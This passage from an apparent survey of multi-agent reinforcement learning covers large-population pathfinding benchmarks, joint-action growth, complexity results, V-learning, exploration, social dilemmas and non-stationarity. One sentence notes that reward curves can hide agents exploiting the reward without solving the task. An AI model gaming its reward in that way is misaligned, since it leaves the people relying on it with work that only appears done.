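The competitions compared whole systems, each with its own mixture of learning and hand-written rules. *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) compares twelve methods on a common set of pathfinding problems with up to 256 agents. The methods include two planners, several pathfinding systems that combine learning with search, and general multi-agent algorithms such as QMIX and VDN, which are standard in StarCraft research.

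When each agent had a single destination, the planner LaCAM did much better than everything else. The learned systems designed for pathfinding came next, and the general algorithms were far behind. The best general algorithm, MAMBA, failed on every problem in a set of city maps unlike those used in training. QMIX and VDN do well with a handful of StarCraft units, but that did not predict their performance here.

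The results were closer when agents kept receiving new destinations. RHCR still led on every measure except how well its computing time scaled with the number of agents, but the general algorithms could compete with the hybrid systems. Skrynnik and colleagues attribute this partly to giving the general algorithms inputs taken from Follower, a hybrid system designed for this version of the task. Much of the earlier difference may therefore have come from what the agents observed.

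The planners also knew the position of every agent, while each learned agent observed only the agents near it, though most of the learned systems had a full map of the obstacles. Part of the planners' lead in POGEMA comes from this difference in information and would remain even if training worked perfectly.

### Copying planners, then matching them

Training a network to copy a planner is easier than training it with a team reward because the planner supplies a good move for each agent at each step, whereas the reward only measures how well the group did. *PRIMAL2* (2020) used imitation for behaviours that its designers found difficult to teach by reinforcement learning alone. *MAPF-GPT* (2024) relied on imitation from the start. Although it trained only on problems with one destination per agent, it could compete with other learned systems when agents kept receiving new destinations.

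Communication between agents was another obstacle. *SCRIMP* (2023) describes how messages turn into noise as a team grows because each agent receives more of them and some contradict each other. Its system filtered messages with an attention network and reportedly kept nearly all its performance in larger teams without retraining. But *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) reports that SCRIMP's running time grew exponentially, which ruled out a comparison with thousands of agents. The newer paper's system, LC-MAPF, took about 0.12 seconds per step with 1,000 agents and 0.65 seconds with 5,000, so its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

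The most direct comparison at large N is in *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (Choe, October 2026), which tested planners and learned systems with 10,000 agents on six maps. The table shows destinations reached per step. For each map, it gives the best result among the planners and the best among the three versions of SILLM, an imitation-learning system.

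| Map | Best planner | SILLM (imitation) | Follower (reinforcement learning) | Choe's policy (reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 42.79 | 42.25 | 8.52 | 42.31 |
| Sorting centre | 44.25 | 43.98 | 27.14 | 44.20 |
| Berlin | 27.12 | 30.02 | 8.78 | 32.99 |
| Paris | 27.10 | 30.89 | 10.08 | 33.17 |
| Random, 10% obstacles | 54.80 | 53.73 | 40.34 | 54.19 |
| Random, 20% obstacles | 45.90 | 44.15 | 26.53 | 47.52 |

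SILLM beat the best planner by 11% on the Berlin map and 14% on the Paris map, and was within 4% of it on the others. But it still needed planners to provide demonstrations and one to resolve conflicts between robots, and the version that did best on the city maps also followed planned routes. In its developers' tests, imitation worked better than their implementation of MAPPO.

Choe's policy used no planner in training or execution. Its throughput was about 22% higher than the best planner's on each city map and 3.5% higher on the denser random map, and it trailed by about 1% or less on the other three maps. It took under 10 milliseconds per step, while WPPL, the strongest planner in the warehouse and the sorting centre, took 1.3 to 1.8 seconds on those two maps. Follower, an older reinforcement learning system, reached only 20% to 74% of the best planner's throughput.

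For this kind of pathfinding, planners therefore no longer beat reinforcement learning at large N. Choe trained a single small network, with about 40,000 weights, rather than 10,000 separate learners. The network takes the whole map as input once per step, and its output guides every agent. Choe trained it on small maps with roughly a hundred agents, treating the population as one system with one reward, the total number of destinations reached. Choe then ran the trained policy on the large maps without further learning.

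The agents also had more room to move, filling only 17% to 26% of the free cells, compared with 98% in the League's most crowded problem. There is no direct comparison between Choe's policy and the planner that Codex Astra wrote.

Contrary to the usual expectation about scale, Choe's policy was slightly behind RHCR when there were few agents, reaching 95% to 99% of its throughput on small random maps with 8 to 64 agents. A planner has time to search thoroughly with few agents but must take shortcuts with thousands. The amount of computation Choe's network needs depends on the size of the map, not on the number of agents.

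### Worlds with large populations

In pathfinding, adding agents mainly increases traffic. Some researchers have built environments to study how large populations behave when agents can also fight or compete for food.

MAgent is a grid world in which simple agents fight battles, hunt or gather food. Its designers reported in 2017 that one GPU server could host up to a million agents because the agents shared a network. In the battle game, armies learned to surround their enemies. In Neural MMO, modelled on online role-playing games, agents search for food and water and can attack each other. In the first experiments, published in 2019, up to 128 agents trained at a time. Agents from larger populations explored more of the map because they had to spread out to find food.

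These recognisable group behaviours are not evidence of expert play. An army that surrounds its enemy has learned a useful tactic against an opponent trained in the same way, but nobody knows how a strong opponent would respond. In Neural MMO, each agent tries to survive rather than pursue a common goal, so there is no natural score for how well the population plays. As Al Omari and colleagues point out, most of the game's complexity comes from the agents' interactions, and research with it focuses on what emerges from them. In Craftax, by contrast, the game itself is difficult and there are only a handful of players.

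The number of agents a simulator can run depends mainly on its software. Skrynnik and colleagues list nine of 28 multi-agent environments, including their own, as able to run more than 1,000 agents at once. They include Neural MMO but not MAgent, although MAgent's designers report that it can run more than 1,000, so sources disagree even on how many agents a simulator can run.

### Small benchmarks and moving standards

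Most research is done at a much smaller scale. Geng and colleagues reviewed about 120 papers on scaling up multi-agent learning and found that the field still deals mostly with few agents or short tasks. According to Skrynnik and colleagues, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is the most common benchmark in papers at the leading conferences. Its largest standard team has 27 units. New contests are often even smaller. For example, AAMAS, a leading conference on multi-agent systems, lists a maritime version of Capture the Flag with three agents per team among its 2026 events (*Competitions*).

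SMAC's battles also varied too little, a flaw unrelated to size. Each map always began with the same units in the same places, and little was random after that, so a team could do well on some maps by learning a fixed sequence of actions and almost ignoring what its units observed. Its successor, SMACv2, varies the units and their starting positions, so agents have to respond to what they observe. This makes SMACv2 a better test of coordination but not a larger one, since its standard teams have 5 to 20 units.

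Relying on a few benchmarks can distort judgements about algorithms. Al Omari and colleagues take IPPO's win over MAPPO in Craftax-Coop as a sign that popular methods are overfitted to a few environments. This evidence is only suggestive, since the comparison used three seeds and the final scores were similar, but the POGEMA results are consistent with it. The algorithms that did worst there were designed and tuned largely on other tasks.

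Results for the same algorithm also vary between studies. In 2022, Gorsane and colleagues proposed a common protocol for cooperative multi-agent learning, with standard settings, performance measures and ways of reporting uncertainty. Skrynnik and colleagues add that reward curves, the usual way of presenting results, can hide cases where agents exploit the reward without solving the task. They therefore score several abilities separately, including how well agents perform on unfamiliar maps and avoid collisions.

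Even with a common evaluation protocol, researchers would have no human baseline for large populations. They could test OpenAI Five against the Dota 2 world champions, but no human experts move 10,000 robots one cell at a time. Many people coordinate in cities and markets, but they don't perform the same task as the agents or receive a comparable score.

POGEMA and the League of Robot Runners instead divide a program's throughput by the best result among the programs tested, so a perfect score means only that no tested program has done better. With 800 robots on the League's 2024 map, No Man's Sky would have scored 1.00 against Kitty Knight, the other leading entry that Eder and colleagues tested. The same performance scores 0.74 against the program that Codex Astra wrote two years later.

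## Joint choices: how the problem grows with the number of agents

Large populations are difficult partly because they have so many joint actions, even before any agent starts to learn. If each agent has 5 actions, N agents have 5^N joint actions, so each new agent multiplies the total by five. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) call this the curse of multiagents in *V-Learning* and point out that it is already prohibitive for ten agents with ten actions each, who have 10 billion joint actions.

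### Counting joint actions

The simplest way to learn which joint action is best is to store an estimated return for each one. The table below shows how many estimates this takes in a single state. Its last two columns show the number that would be needed if the return were a sum of separate terms for each agent, or for each pair of agents.

| Agents | Joint actions | Estimates, one term per agent | Estimates, one term per pair |
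|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 30 | 375 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 50 | 1,125 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 500 | 123,750 |

With ten agents, trying each joint action once in a single state takes almost ten million steps. No computer could store a table with an entry for every joint action of 100 agents.

A neural network can take the joint action as an input, which for 100 agents needs only 500 numbers. This solves the storage problem, but the network has to predict returns for joint actions the agents have never tried. It can do this well only if similar joint actions have similar returns. In the example of five robots lifting a piano, one wrong grip turns success into failure, so the network learns very little from near misses about which joint action would succeed.

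*Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used one-step team games to compare networks that treat every joint action separately with networks that split the return into smaller terms. In one game, there were too many joint actions for the first kind of network to learn the returns in the available training time. The networks that split the return did better, and all of them ranked the suboptimal actions correctly.

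Splitting the return works perfectly for robots cleaning separate flats, because the team's return is a sum. But suppose two agents score 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If the partner chooses at random, each of the five actions is worth 0.2 on average. The best sum of separate terms therefore gives every action the same value, and the agents learn nothing about how to match. Adding a term for the pair would solve this problem but require more estimates. Methods such as QMIX combine the agents' terms more flexibly, but they too must assume something about the form of the return.

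Many policy-gradient methods do not estimate a value for each joint action. MAPPO's critic, for example, does not take actions as input, so MAPPO could train 27 marines in StarCraft without an enormous table of joint-action values. But the agents still have to find a good joint action.

### What the hardness results prove

Theorists have proved that several versions of the multi-agent problem are hard in general, but fewer of these results depend on having many agents than one might expect.

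Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied the Dec-POMDP, a model of a team whose members share a reward but have separate observations. They proved that finding the best joint policy over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a complete problem is as hard as any in its class. No algorithm can solve every case of this joint policy problem in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. With one agent that sees the full state, the problem is P-complete and can be solved in polynomial time. With one agent that has partial observations, it is PSPACE-complete, and known exact methods take exponential time.

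The difficulty comes from the histories of observations on which agents base their actions. If an agent receives one of two observations at each of ten steps, it can encounter 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 different histories. With two actions available after each, it has 2²⁰⁴⁶, or about 10⁶¹⁶, possible policies. A single agent can work out its best action after each history from what that history implies about the state. With two agents, the best action after one agent's history also depends on what its partner would do after every history the partner might have seen.

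The proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which a large grid must be filled with tiles, following rules about which tiles can be next to each other. Each agent sees one position on the grid and chooses a tile for it without seeing its partner's position. The agents lose a point if their choices break a rule. They can be sure of not losing a point only if their policies contain a valid tiling of the whole grid, so finding such policies is at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

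This result covers exact solutions in the worst case, for a planner that already knows the rules of the environment. It does not rule out good approximate policies for ordinary tasks. It also reveals little about how difficulty grows with the number of agents, because the problem is already NEXP-complete with two. The problem can be easier when agents affect each other less. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers teams whose observations together reveal the full state. If the agents' movements and observations are also independent, the problem is NP-complete. If the agents also have a single shared goal and uniform costs, it is P-complete.

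Finding a Nash equilibrium becomes harder as N grows. Suppose an algorithm can learn the players' payoffs only by querying one joint action at a time. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) proves that the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of players, even with two actions per player and a randomised algorithm. That proof uses a strict definition of approximate equilibrium. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved the same for the usual definition, in which no player can gain more than a small fixed amount by deviating. Letting the players communicate does not help in general. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) shows that they may have to exchange an exponential amount of information, even if a small fraction of them are allowed to play badly.

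These bounds apply to games in which each player's payoff can depend arbitrarily on everyone else's actions. Real problems usually have more structure. For example, a commuter's delay depends on how many cars are on the road and hardly at all on who is driving them.

The bounds also matter less for teams, which can easily find an approximate equilibrium but may gain very little from it. Suppose 100 agents share a payoff between 0 and 1, which they can measure exactly, and want a joint action that no single agent can improve by more than 0.1. They can start anywhere, test each agent's four alternative actions, and switch whenever one raises the payoff by more than 0.1. They can make at most nine such switches, so they need no more than about 4,000 queries. But they may stop at a joint action with a very low payoff. If only one of the 8 × 10⁶⁹ joint actions has a payoff above 0, they will almost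 certainly stop where they started.

Other results concern coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium. Agents may coordinate through a shared random signal, as drivers do with traffic lights, and no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and follow its own policy. Such equilibria are easy to compute in one-step games.

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) showed that this advantage disappears in games with many steps if the policy must be stationary, meaning it depends only on the current state. Finding even an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard with two players who take turns. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding it. The proof applies to equilibria in which no player can gain from deviating in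 any state. If this condition need only hold on average over starting states, the proof relies on an additional conjecture. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) extends the result to games in which only one of the two players affects the next state.

Unlike the NEXP result, PPAD-hardness does not prove that fast algorithms are impossible, although most theorists believe they are. The hardness result also doesn't apply if policies may depend on the step number as well as the state, because a planner can then compute an equilibrium by working backwards from the last step. Daskalakis and colleagues also gave an algorithm that learns such an equilibrium from experience in polynomial time. The hardness result already holds for two players, so it cannot explain why 1,000 agents do worse than ten.

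### V-learning avoids the product

Agents can learn a coarse correlated equilibrium without trying every joint action, which is the most encouraging theoretical result for large N. Jin and colleagues' algorithm, V-learning, does this by having each agent learn the value of states rather than joint actions.

Consider a game with S states and episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. For every state and step, an agent keeps an estimate V of its future reward, a count of its visits, and a probability for each of its own actions. It starts with the highest possible estimates and equal probabilities. At each step it does the following:

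1. It draws an action from its own probabilities, then observes its reward r and the next state s′.
2. It adds 1 to the visit count, t, for the state it was in.
3. It updates its estimate to (1 − α)V + α(r + V(s′) + β), where α = (H + 1)/(H + t), and caps the result at the highest reward still possible. The bonus β is larger for states with few visits, which encourages exploration.
4. It calculates a loss, (H − r − V(s′))/H, and passes this to a bandit algorithm, which adjusts the action probabilities.

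With ten-step episodes, the first visit to a state replaces the old estimate completely. The tenth visit has a weight of 0.55, and the hundredth 0.1.

A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options and learns from the losses. V-learning uses a type that works even if an adversary sets the losses, so each agent can ignore the others' actions. However the others behave or change, the agent does almost as well over time as it would have done with the best fixed choice. When this holds for every agent, no agent has much to gain by deviating alone, which is the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium.

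After training, the agents pick a random past training episode. At each step, they pick an earlier visit to the current state and use the probabilities they had then, rather than their final ones. All the agents receive the same random seed before they start, so they pick the same moments from training. The seed is their shared signal, and they need no further communication.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, V-learning needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes, where A is the largest number of actions any one agent has and ε is the largest acceptable gain from deviating. The best earlier method needed H⁴S²/ε² multiplied by the number of joint actions. For 100 agents with five actions each, V-learning replaces a factor of about 8 × 10⁶⁹ with a factor of 5. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reaches a similar bound with a variant of the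 algorithm.

The guarantee is still far from practical. With H = 10, S = 100, A = 5 and ε = 1, the formula gives 50 million episodes for a very small problem. A more serious problem is that S may grow with the number of agents. V-learning assumes that every agent sees the full state, and 100 robots on a map with 1,000 cells can be arranged in more than 10²⁹⁷ ways. V-learning removes the product over actions, but a product over positions can be just as large. Agents must also store their probabilities from the whole of training. Because they replay past visits, their behaviour depends on the history of the episode as well as the current state. The algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues avoids this dependence on history, and the number of samples it needs grows linearly with the number of agents.

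The other drawback is that the agents may reach a bad outcome. Every Nash equilibrium, including the bad ones, is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, and V-learning's guarantee doesn't specify which one the agents reach. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) proved that in many-player games with compact descriptions, it is NP-hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one.

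The proof starts with a game in which it is hard to tell whether any joint action reaches a target payoff. It then adds an action that lets each player opt out. If everyone opts out, the players receive a small total payoff, and anyone who opts back in alone gets nothing, so the arrangement is stable. Finding a better equilibrium would solve the original hard problem by showing that the target is reachable. With 100 players, the stable arrangement can yield as little as 1% of the target.

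This is again a worst case. Barman and Ligett also found an efficient way to compute nearly the best correlated equilibrium in aggregative games, where each player's payoff depends on its own action and a short summary of everyone else's actions. Traffic on a single road is roughly such a game. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapts V-learning to aggregative games with many steps. The adapted algorithm is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one.

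### Finding a good joint action by chance

Some tasks, like lifting a piano, give a reward only when every agent takes a particular action. If N agents explore independently and each tries the required action with probability p, they all do so at the same time with probability p^N.

Agents that have nearly learned the task have the same problem. If each is right 90% of the time, ten agents succeed together 35% of the time, but 100 agents succeed only about once in 38,000 attempts. For 100 agents to succeed half the time, each must be right 99.3% of the time. Tasks that need several correct joint actions in a row are harder still. The problem is much milder when the reward rises with each agent that gets its part right, because an agent can then improve without waiting for all the others.

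Researchers have tried to improve on random exploration by giving agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) bases the bonus on the whole team's observations. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) gives each agent a bonus for its own contribution to the team's exploration, because agents whose bonuses are calculated separately often duplicate each other's search. Agents trained this way learned faster in tasks with sparse rewards.

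*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) measures novelty in each agent's own states rather than in the much larger joint space, and limits exploration that would disrupt existing cooperation. It reports consistent improvements on three standard benchmarks.

Whether agents should search their actions separately or jointly depends on the task. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a two-agent example in which only one agent's action affects the reward. If each agent has 100 actions, searching them separately takes at most 200 steps, while searching the pairs can take 9,901. If the reward depends on both actions, separate searches may never find it. A bonus for new joint observations becomes less useful as the number of agents grows. With 100 agents, almost every joint observation is new, so the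 bonus is nearly the same for promising situations and useless ones.

### When the safe action looks better

Agents may try the best joint action many times and still learn to avoid it. This can happen in the penalty game, a standard test that appears in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020). Two agents choose actions simultaneously and both receive the reward in the table, where k is zero or negative.

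| | Partner plays left | Partner plays middle | Partner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | k | 0 | 10 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Right** | 10 | 0 | k |

The best outcome is 10, when one agent plays left and the other plays right. Suppose k = −25 and both agents begin by choosing at random. The average reward is then (−25 + 0 + 10)/3 = −5 for left and for right, and (0 + 2 + 0)/3, or about 0.67, for middle, so both agents learn to play middle. Once they do, an agent that tries left or right alone gets 0 instead of 2, so both keep playing middle. This is relative overgeneralisation, which arises because each agent judges an action by its average result with an unskilled partner.

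In this game, middle has the highest average payoff whenever k is below −8. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports results that fit this calculation. With k = 0, all four algorithms it compares scored 250, the maximum. With k at −25 or lower, three of them scored 50, which is what agents earn by playing middle for 25 rounds. The fourth, an optimistic version of MAPPO, still scored 250.

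As the number of agents grows, the average reward of each agent's individual actions can become a more misleading guide to the best joint choice. In the team game from *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks*, each of N agents has one ambitious action and two safe ones. The team receives N if all the agents choose the ambitious action, N/2 if none do, and 0 if only some do. The ambitious joint action is therefore worth twice as much as the safe one, however many agents there are. But when the other agents choose at random, an agent's safe and ambitious actions have equal average rewards in a team of two. A safe action's average reward is 16 times as high as the ambitious action's with six agents, and 256 times as high with ten.

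Better-informed critics do not solve this. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds, in a similar game, that a central critic makes cooperation no easier than separate critics do. The central critic may correctly rate the ambitious joint action highest, but each agent's update still averages over its partner's current behavior. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) constructs a two-agent team problem in which policy gradient provably converges to the worse of two joint policies when it starts near that policy. This happens even with exact gradients, so the problem is not only a lack of data.

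Optimistic methods give more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones, on the assumption that a bad result may be the partner's fault and will become rarer as the partner learns. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as a preference for risk. In its two-agent grid world, ordinary learners tended to settle at a location where a partner's mistakes did little harm, while optimistic learners more often reached the better one. But if an action fails because of randomness in the environment rather than the partner's mistakes, an optimistic agent may keep taking it long after it should have stopped.

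Agents may also have to choose between equally good conventions, such as driving on the left or the right. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) examines how group size affects this choice. Randomly paired agents each named one of two words and scored when the words matched. The agents chose their words using probabilities taken from language models. These probabilities depended on the agents' recent encounters but did not change through training.

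Groups of almost every size reached agreement, but the word they agreed on was more predictable in larger groups. For one pair of words and one model, the share of runs ending in the favoured word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the population grew. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few lucky early matches could decide the result in a small group, but their effect averaged out in a large one. Both words earned the same reward here. If one convention were better and the dynamics favoured the other, a small group would sometimes reach the better one by luck, but a large population might never reach it.

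### Group size and selfish incentives

Agents with separate rewards have a further problem, which better exploration cannot fix. Suppose each of N agents has one unit and can keep it or contribute it to a common fund. The fund triples and the agents share it equally, so each unit contributed returns 3/N of a unit to the agent that contributed it.

With two agents, a contributor gets back 1.5 units for each unit it puts in, so even a selfish agent gains by contributing. With three agents, it gets back exactly what it put in, and with ten, it gets back only 0.3 of each unit. If all ten contributed, each would have 3 units, compared with 1 if nobody did, but each does better by keeping its own unit whatever the others do. A perfect learner would therefore learn to contribute nothing, and the low total return would result from the incentives rather than a failure of the algorithm.

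Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, studied a remedy in which each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. In the game above, contributing then benefits an agent only if s is less than 3/N. With ten agents, each would have to give away more than 70% of its reward, and with 100 agents, more than 97%.

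Willis, Du and colleagues tested this on games from Melting Pot, a suite described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). Its games have 2 to 16 players, and most have about eight. In Commons Harvest, agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby and never grow back in an empty patch. The researchers trained a separate PPO policy for each agent, starting with one agent and adding others up to seven. With two to four agents, the agents preserved the apples in all five training runs. With five to seven, they stripped the patches and total reward collapsed. An agent gets all the reward for an apple it picks, but the slower regrowth reduces the harvest for everyone.

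The seven agents' total reward recovered to an average of 540 when each kept only 29% of its own reward, compared with 208 when each kept 46%. That was still less than one agent had collected alone, and the group would have done better if six agents had stayed idle. Correcting the incentives therefore left a large coordination problem.

Commons Harvest may not be typical. In Clean Up, where agents must keep a river clean for apples to grow, total reward rose steadily up to seven agents. But the researchers had scaled apple growth and pollution to the number of agents, so larger groups also had more to harvest.

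In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared larger groups. They asked three language models to write strategies for simple games as computer programs, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. They then simulated 512 users who played in groups of 4 or 64 and tended to copy the choices of users with higher payoffs. The table shows total payoff after many rounds of copying, on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

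| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster if half contribute | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

The common fund in this study doubled in value, so the return on each unit contributed was 0.5 in groups of 4 and about 0.03 in groups of 64. The larger groups had weaker incentives as well as more members, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Small groups were also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, whose high payoffs encouraged others to copy them. The agents were anonymous and could not communicate, and their strategies spread by imitation instead of reinforcement learning.

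Experiments with people come closer to separating group size from incentives. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) found that larger groups cooperated more when the benefit of full cooperation grew in proportion to their size, and less when the benefit stayed constant. In a follow-up, *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II* (2015), the benefit grew with the number of cooperators up to a point and then levelled off, and the effect of group size changed direction as groups grew. People are not reinforcement learners, but these results suggest that when cooperation falls in larger groups, incentives may be responsible as well as size.

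A designer who controls all the agents can remove the conflict during training by giving them a single shared reward, but the agents may not cooperate in other settings. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine language-model agents on a shared reward. In separate tests of collective action, cooperation did not improve uniformly over training and still depended on the incentives and whether the rules were enforced.

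## Non-stationarity: every agent learns while the others change

Even when agents share a goal and a good joint action is easy to find, each agent has to learn from experience that depends partly on how the other agents behave. That experience goes out of date as the others learn and change their behavior.

### The environment that one agent faces

Suppose every agent can see the state s. When agent i takes action aᵢ, the next state also depends on **a**₋ᵢ, the list of everyone else's actions. Agent i does not choose those, so the probability that its own action leads to state s′ is an average over what the others might do:

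Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s, aᵢ, **a**₋ᵢ, s′) × ∏ πⱼ(aⱼ | s).

The sum runs over every combination of the others' actions, and the product runs over every agent j except i. The expected reward has the same form, with Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, **a**₋ᵢ) in place of T. The environment fixes T and Rᵢ, but the policies πⱼ change as the other agents learn, so Pᵢ and the expected reward can change even when agent i's own policy stays the same. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) showed that partial observability adds further terms that depend on the others' policies.

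Two robots meet at a doorway that fits only one. A robot that enters gains 1 point if the other waits and loses 1 point if the other also enters, while a robot that waits gets nothing. If the other robot enters 10% of the time, entering earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average. Once the other robot has learned to enter 60% of the time, entering earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so waiting is now the better action even though the doorway hasn't changed.

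Non-stationarity breaks an assumption behind the standard convergence proof for Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. A single agent that stores these estimates in a table will converge on the correct values if it keeps trying every action in every state and gradually shrinks its adjustments. But the proof requires fixed transition probabilities and expected rewards. With several learners, an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays the same, so the guarantee no longer holds, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains. V-learning still has a guarantee, though an impractical one.

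The problem can grow quickly with the number of agents, N. If each update changes an agent's action in a given state with probability 1%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one other agent acts differently is 1 − 0.99^(N−1). This is about 9% for 10 agents, 63% for 100 and more than 99.99% for 1,000. Keeping it at 9% with 1,000 agents would require lowering each agent's probability of change to about 0.009%.

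These figures exaggerate the problem when agents depend on only a few others. For a robot affected only by its eight nearest neighbours, the chance is about 8%, however large the fleet. Small independent changes also tend to cancel out when an agent's reward depends only on a total, such as the number of cars on a road, but not when everyone responds to the same traffic jam in the same way.

### Smaller steps for larger teams

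Simultaneous updates can lower the team's return even when each update would have raised it alone. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Two agents draw their actions from normal distributions with means of −0.25 and 0.25, and their shared reward is the product of the two actions. The expected reward is about −0.06. Raising the first agent's mean alone would increase it, as would lowering the second's alone. If both agents make these changes by 1, the most the example allows, the means become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to about −0.56. If both change by only 0.1, it rises to about −0.02.

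PPO limits the size of each step because of a theorem about single agents:

new return ≥ estimated return − 4γξα² / (1 − γ)².

The estimate uses data from the old policy, and ξ is the largest possible advantage. The term α is the total variation distance between the old and new policies, which is roughly the probability that the update changes the agent's action. As the step gets smaller, α² shrinks faster than the estimated gain, so a small enough step in a good direction is sure to help.

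Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* that this theorem does not cover IPPO and MAPPO, because they limit each agent's change separately while all the agents change at once. They proved a different bound, in which the improvement for any agent is at least

[ΣUⱼ − 2Nγξα / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

Here Uⱼ is the estimated gain from agent j's update, and α is now the sum of all the agents' total variation distances. One way to keep α within a limit δ is to allow each agent a change of at most δ/N.

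The bound is very loose. The estimated gains total at most 2ξα, but with ten agents and γ = 0.99 the penalty is 990 times that, so the bound cannot guarantee an improvement at this discount factor, however small the steps are. It is more useful as a guide to how step sizes should change with N.

Smaller steps slow learning. If PPO's clipping limit held exactly, raising an action's probability from 10% to 80% would take 12 updates at the usual limit of 0.2. Dividing the limit by the number of agents would increase this to 106 updates for ten agents, about 1,040 for 100 and about 10,400 for 1,000.

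Sun and colleagues tested clipping limits on StarCraft maps with up to 27 agents. At a fixed limit of 0.1, the total change across the team grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. Learning stalled early at limits of 0.5 and 1.0, especially with 10 and 27 agents, and the researchers recommend values such as 0.08, 0.05 or 0.03 for maps with that many agents. But with five and eight agents, a limit of 0.01 made the steps too small to improve the policies effectively. The range of team sizes is too narrow to establish whether the best limit keeps falling in proportion to N.

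Giving each agent an equal share is sufficient but not necessary. Multiplying the agents' probability ratios and clipping the product, as TiZero does, gave better results than clipping each ratio separately, even with 27 agents. However, the comparison used the same numerical limit for both methods, and that limit is much tighter when applied to the whole team's product.

### Old experience misleads new learners

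Deep Q-learning makes the problem worse by reusing old data. The agent stores its experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, which makes learning more stable and uses each experience many times. An old record of what followed an action is still accurate when there is only one agent, but with several, it may reflect how teammates behaved thousands of updates ago.

Foerster and colleagues tried two remedies. The first weights each stored experience by the probability that the other agents would take their recorded actions now, divided by the probability when the experience was collected. If a teammate's probability of taking its recorded action has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, the weight is 0.2, so the experience counts for less.

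The weight is a product of one ratio per teammate, so it becomes more erratic as the team grows. If nine teammates are each 10% less likely to repeat their actions, the weight is 0.39. With 99 teammates, it is about 0.00003, or about 12,500 if each is instead 10% more likely to repeat its action. The researchers had to limit the weights and take a root that depended on team size, even though their teams had only three or five agents. These adjustments reduce the variance but introduce bias.

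The second remedy adds a "fingerprint" to each observation, consisting of the training iteration and the current rate of random exploration. The network can then learn that the same situation was worth less early in training, when teammates often acted at random. These two numbers are enough for a team of any size because the network only has to distinguish the policies its teammates had during training, not every policy they could have had.

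In StarCraft battles with three or five marines on each side, fingerprints greatly improved networks without memory, while weighting helped only slightly. Recurrent networks, which remember earlier observations, benefited less. They could partly infer the stage of training from how randomly their teammates moved. At this scale, ordinary replay also worked better in every case than discarding old data.

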